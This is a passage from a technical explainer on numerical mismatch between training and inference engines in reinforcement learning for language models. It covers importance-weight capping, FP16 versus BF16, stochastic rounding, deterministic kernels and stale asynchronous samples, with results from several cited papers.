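*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) instead subtracts the sampler's average of ∇log π at each position. In the example that average is −0.090, so subtracting it makes the average zero without any weights. The method needs the engine to report probabilities for many possible tokens, not just the one it chose.

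Leaving out the cap is risky too. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact token weights raise their bound on the gradient's squared error more than twentyfold. They also point out that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens with low p. If a token's odds are three times higher in the training program than in the engine, p/q is 2.8 when p is 10% but only 1.02 when p is 99%. They therefore lower the cap as p rises. This gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

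Weighting each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two programs doesn't correct for the difference in how likely they are to produce the preceding text. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response does, but the product is noisy. Developers therefore cap it or discard responses whose product exceeds a limit, and both methods add bias.

With these corrections, some developers accept a larger mismatch to generate responses faster. Qiu and colleagues sampled in FP8, an 8-bit format, while training in BF16. This made generation 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model. With token weights capped at 2, accuracy closely followed that of BF16 sampling. The 8-billion-parameter model was noticeably less accurate without the weights.

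Reweighting has another limit. It estimates the gradient for the training program's policy, but users receive text from an inference engine, so even perfect weights would satisfy assumption 5 only for a policy that isn't deployed. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) treats this as a change of objective and proposes accepting updates according to their effect on the engine's policy.

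### From BF16 to FP16

BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for a number's exponent and 7 for its fraction. FP16, an older format, uses 5 and 10. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times finer, but it covers a much smaller range. Very small gradients can round to zero in FP16 unless the program multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by it, which standard libraries do automatically.

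Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that BF16's coarse rounding is the root cause of the mismatch. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer competition problems and compared the log-probabilities that the two programs computed for each whole response. Using FP16 in both programs made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. By the earlier formula, reducing a standard deviation of 1 by this factor would raise the effective sample size from 37% to 99.8%.

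They then trained the same model with RLVR on 1,460 problems that it initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries:

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
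| GRPO, discarding responses with large weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with uncapped response weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically, so capping token weights, discarding responses, or using GSPO (a variant of GRPO that computes one ratio for the whole response) no longer clearly helped. Dropping the corrections to GRPO also saves an extra pass through the network, which takes about a quarter of the training computation.

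Training in FP16 was also more stable or faster in Qi and colleagues' other experiments, which included a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model derived from Llama. Training in BF16 and sampling in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower.

However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports an FP16 run that collapsed much like the BF16 run. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 13,000 problems, whereas Qi and colleagues' main test used a small set chosen to be solvable. FP16 reduces the mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee a stable run.

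### Updates that never reach the sampler

The number format can also delay weight updates to the inference engine. The optimiser usually keeps a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, and the training program rounds each weight to the nearest BF16 value for sampling. Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart. If a master weight starts on one of these values and moves by 10⁻⁶ per step in the same direction, the sampling copy doesn't change for about 61 steps, until the master weight passes the halfway point to the next value.

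Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured this effect on Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Only 0.4–0.5% of the sampler's weights changed at each step, and its policy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser. In a test on 64 logic puzzles, one step raised the accuracy of a 32-bit sampler from 17% to 84%, while the BF16 sampler was still at 19% after three steps.

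The usual diagnostics miss this lag because the training program also rounds the weights to BF16 when it computes probabilities. Its log-probabilities therefore agree with the inference engine's, typically to within 0.01 per token. But the gap between the master copy and the sampler grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics and to 0.45 on logic puzzles. In a sense, assumption 4 still holds, since the samples and the gradient come from the same rounded policy, but the optimiser applies that gradient to the master copy.

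Gao and Gao replace rounding to nearest with stochastic rounding. A weight 30% of the way from one BF16 value to the next has a 30% chance of being rounded up, so the rounded weight equals the master weight on average. An update of 10⁻⁶ to a weight near 0.02 then changes that chance by 0.8 percentage points instead of having no effect. The training program must also compute the loss with the same randomly rounded weights as the sampler. Otherwise, the rounding itself creates a mismatch. When the weights differed, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61% to 13% within 20 steps.

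In 25 paired RLVR runs, the method finished more than one point ahead in 18, within one point in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. The largest gain was on zebra puzzles, which require long chains of deduction. Accuracy on these puzzles averaged 57% over four runs with the method, against 33% over three runs with ordinary rounding, although one of the four also collapsed near the end. The extra rounding took about 20 milliseconds per step, out of at least 31 seconds.

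The lag sometimes helps. On a task about list functions, the model trained with stochastic rounding soon stopped writing out its reasoning and reached 52% accuracy, compared with 67% under ordinary rounding. Exporting a moving average of the weights restored a controlled lag and raised accuracy to 71%. The experiments used a single training program and models of at most 4 billion parameters. Many configurations had only one seed, so the average gain is more reliable than most individual comparisons.

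The lag also complicates the switch to FP16. After one run with ordinary rounding, a BF16 export of the master weights solved 58.5% of a set of programming problems, but an FP16 export solved only 16.5%. The FP16 export preserved accumulated weight changes that the sampler had never used, so their effect was never tested during training. A developer who trains with BF16 sampling should therefore evaluate the model again before deploying it in FP16.

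### Exact agreement, replayed routing and smaller steps

Deterministic kernels restore assumption 4, apart from staleness, by making both programs add numbers in the same order. Zhang, Ding and colleagues arrange every sum as a fixed binary tree, so the order no longer depends on the number of processors. With vLLM sampling on four processors and FSDP as the training program, the KL divergence between the two was exactly zero. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics reached 73% accuracy with these kernels, compared with 60% with ordinary ones. Generation took 22–63% longer with the new kernels, which were not yet fully optimised. If developers deploy the model with the same kernels, the deployed policy also matches the trained policy exactly.

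In routing replay, the inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training program uses the same ones. This removes a major source of the heavy tail but leaves ordinary rounding differences. Qiu and colleagues recommend it for cases where capped weights aren't enough, but did not test it. They found that running the router in FP8 produced the largest mismatch early in training, and that running it in BF16 was enough to remove most of the excess.

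Lowering the learning rate can keep the mismatch from growing, but it doesn't make the two programs agree or restore the correct weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the mismatch rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed, and that reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed it. They conclude that the mismatch is partly an optimisation problem, and hypothesise that training moves the model's parameters into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects.

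Since a low learning rate slows early training, the schedule starts at the normal rate and then halves it at regular intervals. The length of the interval depends on when responses suddenly get longer. In the paper's experiments, response length roughly tripled about 100 steps into training. The paper's bound on the gradient error grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times larger. The schedule stabilised models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the best interval (about 1.8 times the number of steps before the increase) comes from only these two models.

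Li, Zhou and Lan instead found that the numerical discrepancy stayed nearly constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps and may have ended before any growth began. Lower learning rates also worsen the lag that Gao and Gao found. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a weight near 0.02 must move in the same direction for about 610 steps before its BF16 copy changes. The sampler could therefore fall further behind the optimiser despite the agreement that Zhang, Li and colleagues measured.

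The evidence doesn't favour a single form of reweighting. Of the methods that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested at a constant learning rate, only capping token weights prevented collapse. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, capping token weights failed, but discarding whole responses worked. In the VeXact experiments, combining the two methods came closest to matching the zero-mismatch run, but developers without such a run for comparison have to choose the limits by trial and error.

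### Deliberately stale samples

Asynchronous training avoids idle processors, but its samples come from outdated weights, which adds a second source of disagreement. With p_old for the training program's probability at the sampler's weights, Li, Zhou and Lan split the total exactly:

log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

The first bracket is the policy lag caused by the updates, and the second is the numerical discrepancy between the programs. Lag can reinforce itself, because a biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, which increases the bias of the next update. Numerical discrepancy has no such direct feedback.

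To compare the two, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, using either an 8-bit sampler with current weights or a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights. The table gives test accuracy, which was 46.5% with ordinary on-policy training.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
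| Weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering alone was enough for the numerical mismatch, but stale samples also needed weights. Li, Zhou and Lan report that Marek and Ryabinin found a similar pattern, and that PPO in their experiments survived staleness but collapsed with an 8-bit sampler. A correction that works for one source of mismatch can therefore fail for the other.

Even the best correction for stale samples remained 14 points below on-policy training. The sampler was never updated in 40 steps, which is an extreme case, but the result suggests that updating the sampler's model weights works better than sophisticated reweighting of its samples. In a larger model, capped importance weights began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore copy the current model weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample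 size falls below that threshold. A KL penalty can also stabilise asynchronous runs, as the comparison of estimators showed.

Some justifications of these algorithms don't need assumption 4. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a GRPO-like update without assuming any particular source of samples. This may help explain why such methods often tolerate somewhat stale samples, but the runs above show that this tolerance has limits.

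### What changes with shorter responses

All the training runs in these comparisons used RLVR, mostly on mathematics, puzzles and code, so none tested how numerical mismatch interacts with a learned reward model. The mismatch is less harmful when responses are shorter. With independent errors of 0.01 per token, the total error for a 200-token chat response has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the effective sample size is 98%. If all errors have the same sign, the total is still 50 times smaller than for 10,000 tokens, and the bound of Zhang, Li and colleagues is 2,500 times smaller. The mismatch is therefore probably a minor problem for short replies from an ordinary model in BF16. It is more of a concern with an 8-bit sampler or a mixture-of-experts model, because a single large disagreement can distort even a short response.

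Whether a weight update is lost to rounding depends on the learning rate and the size of the weight, not directly on the length of the response. At the default learning rate of Hugging Face's PPO trainer, 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 needs about 20 full steps to change in a BF16 copy. At the rate OpenAI used for its style tasks in 2019, it needs about 4. Gao and Gao found little difference between the rounding methods on tasks with short answers, so the lag in the BF16 copy may do little harm there. But many current chat models reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, and errors accumulate in RLHF on such models as they do in RLVR.
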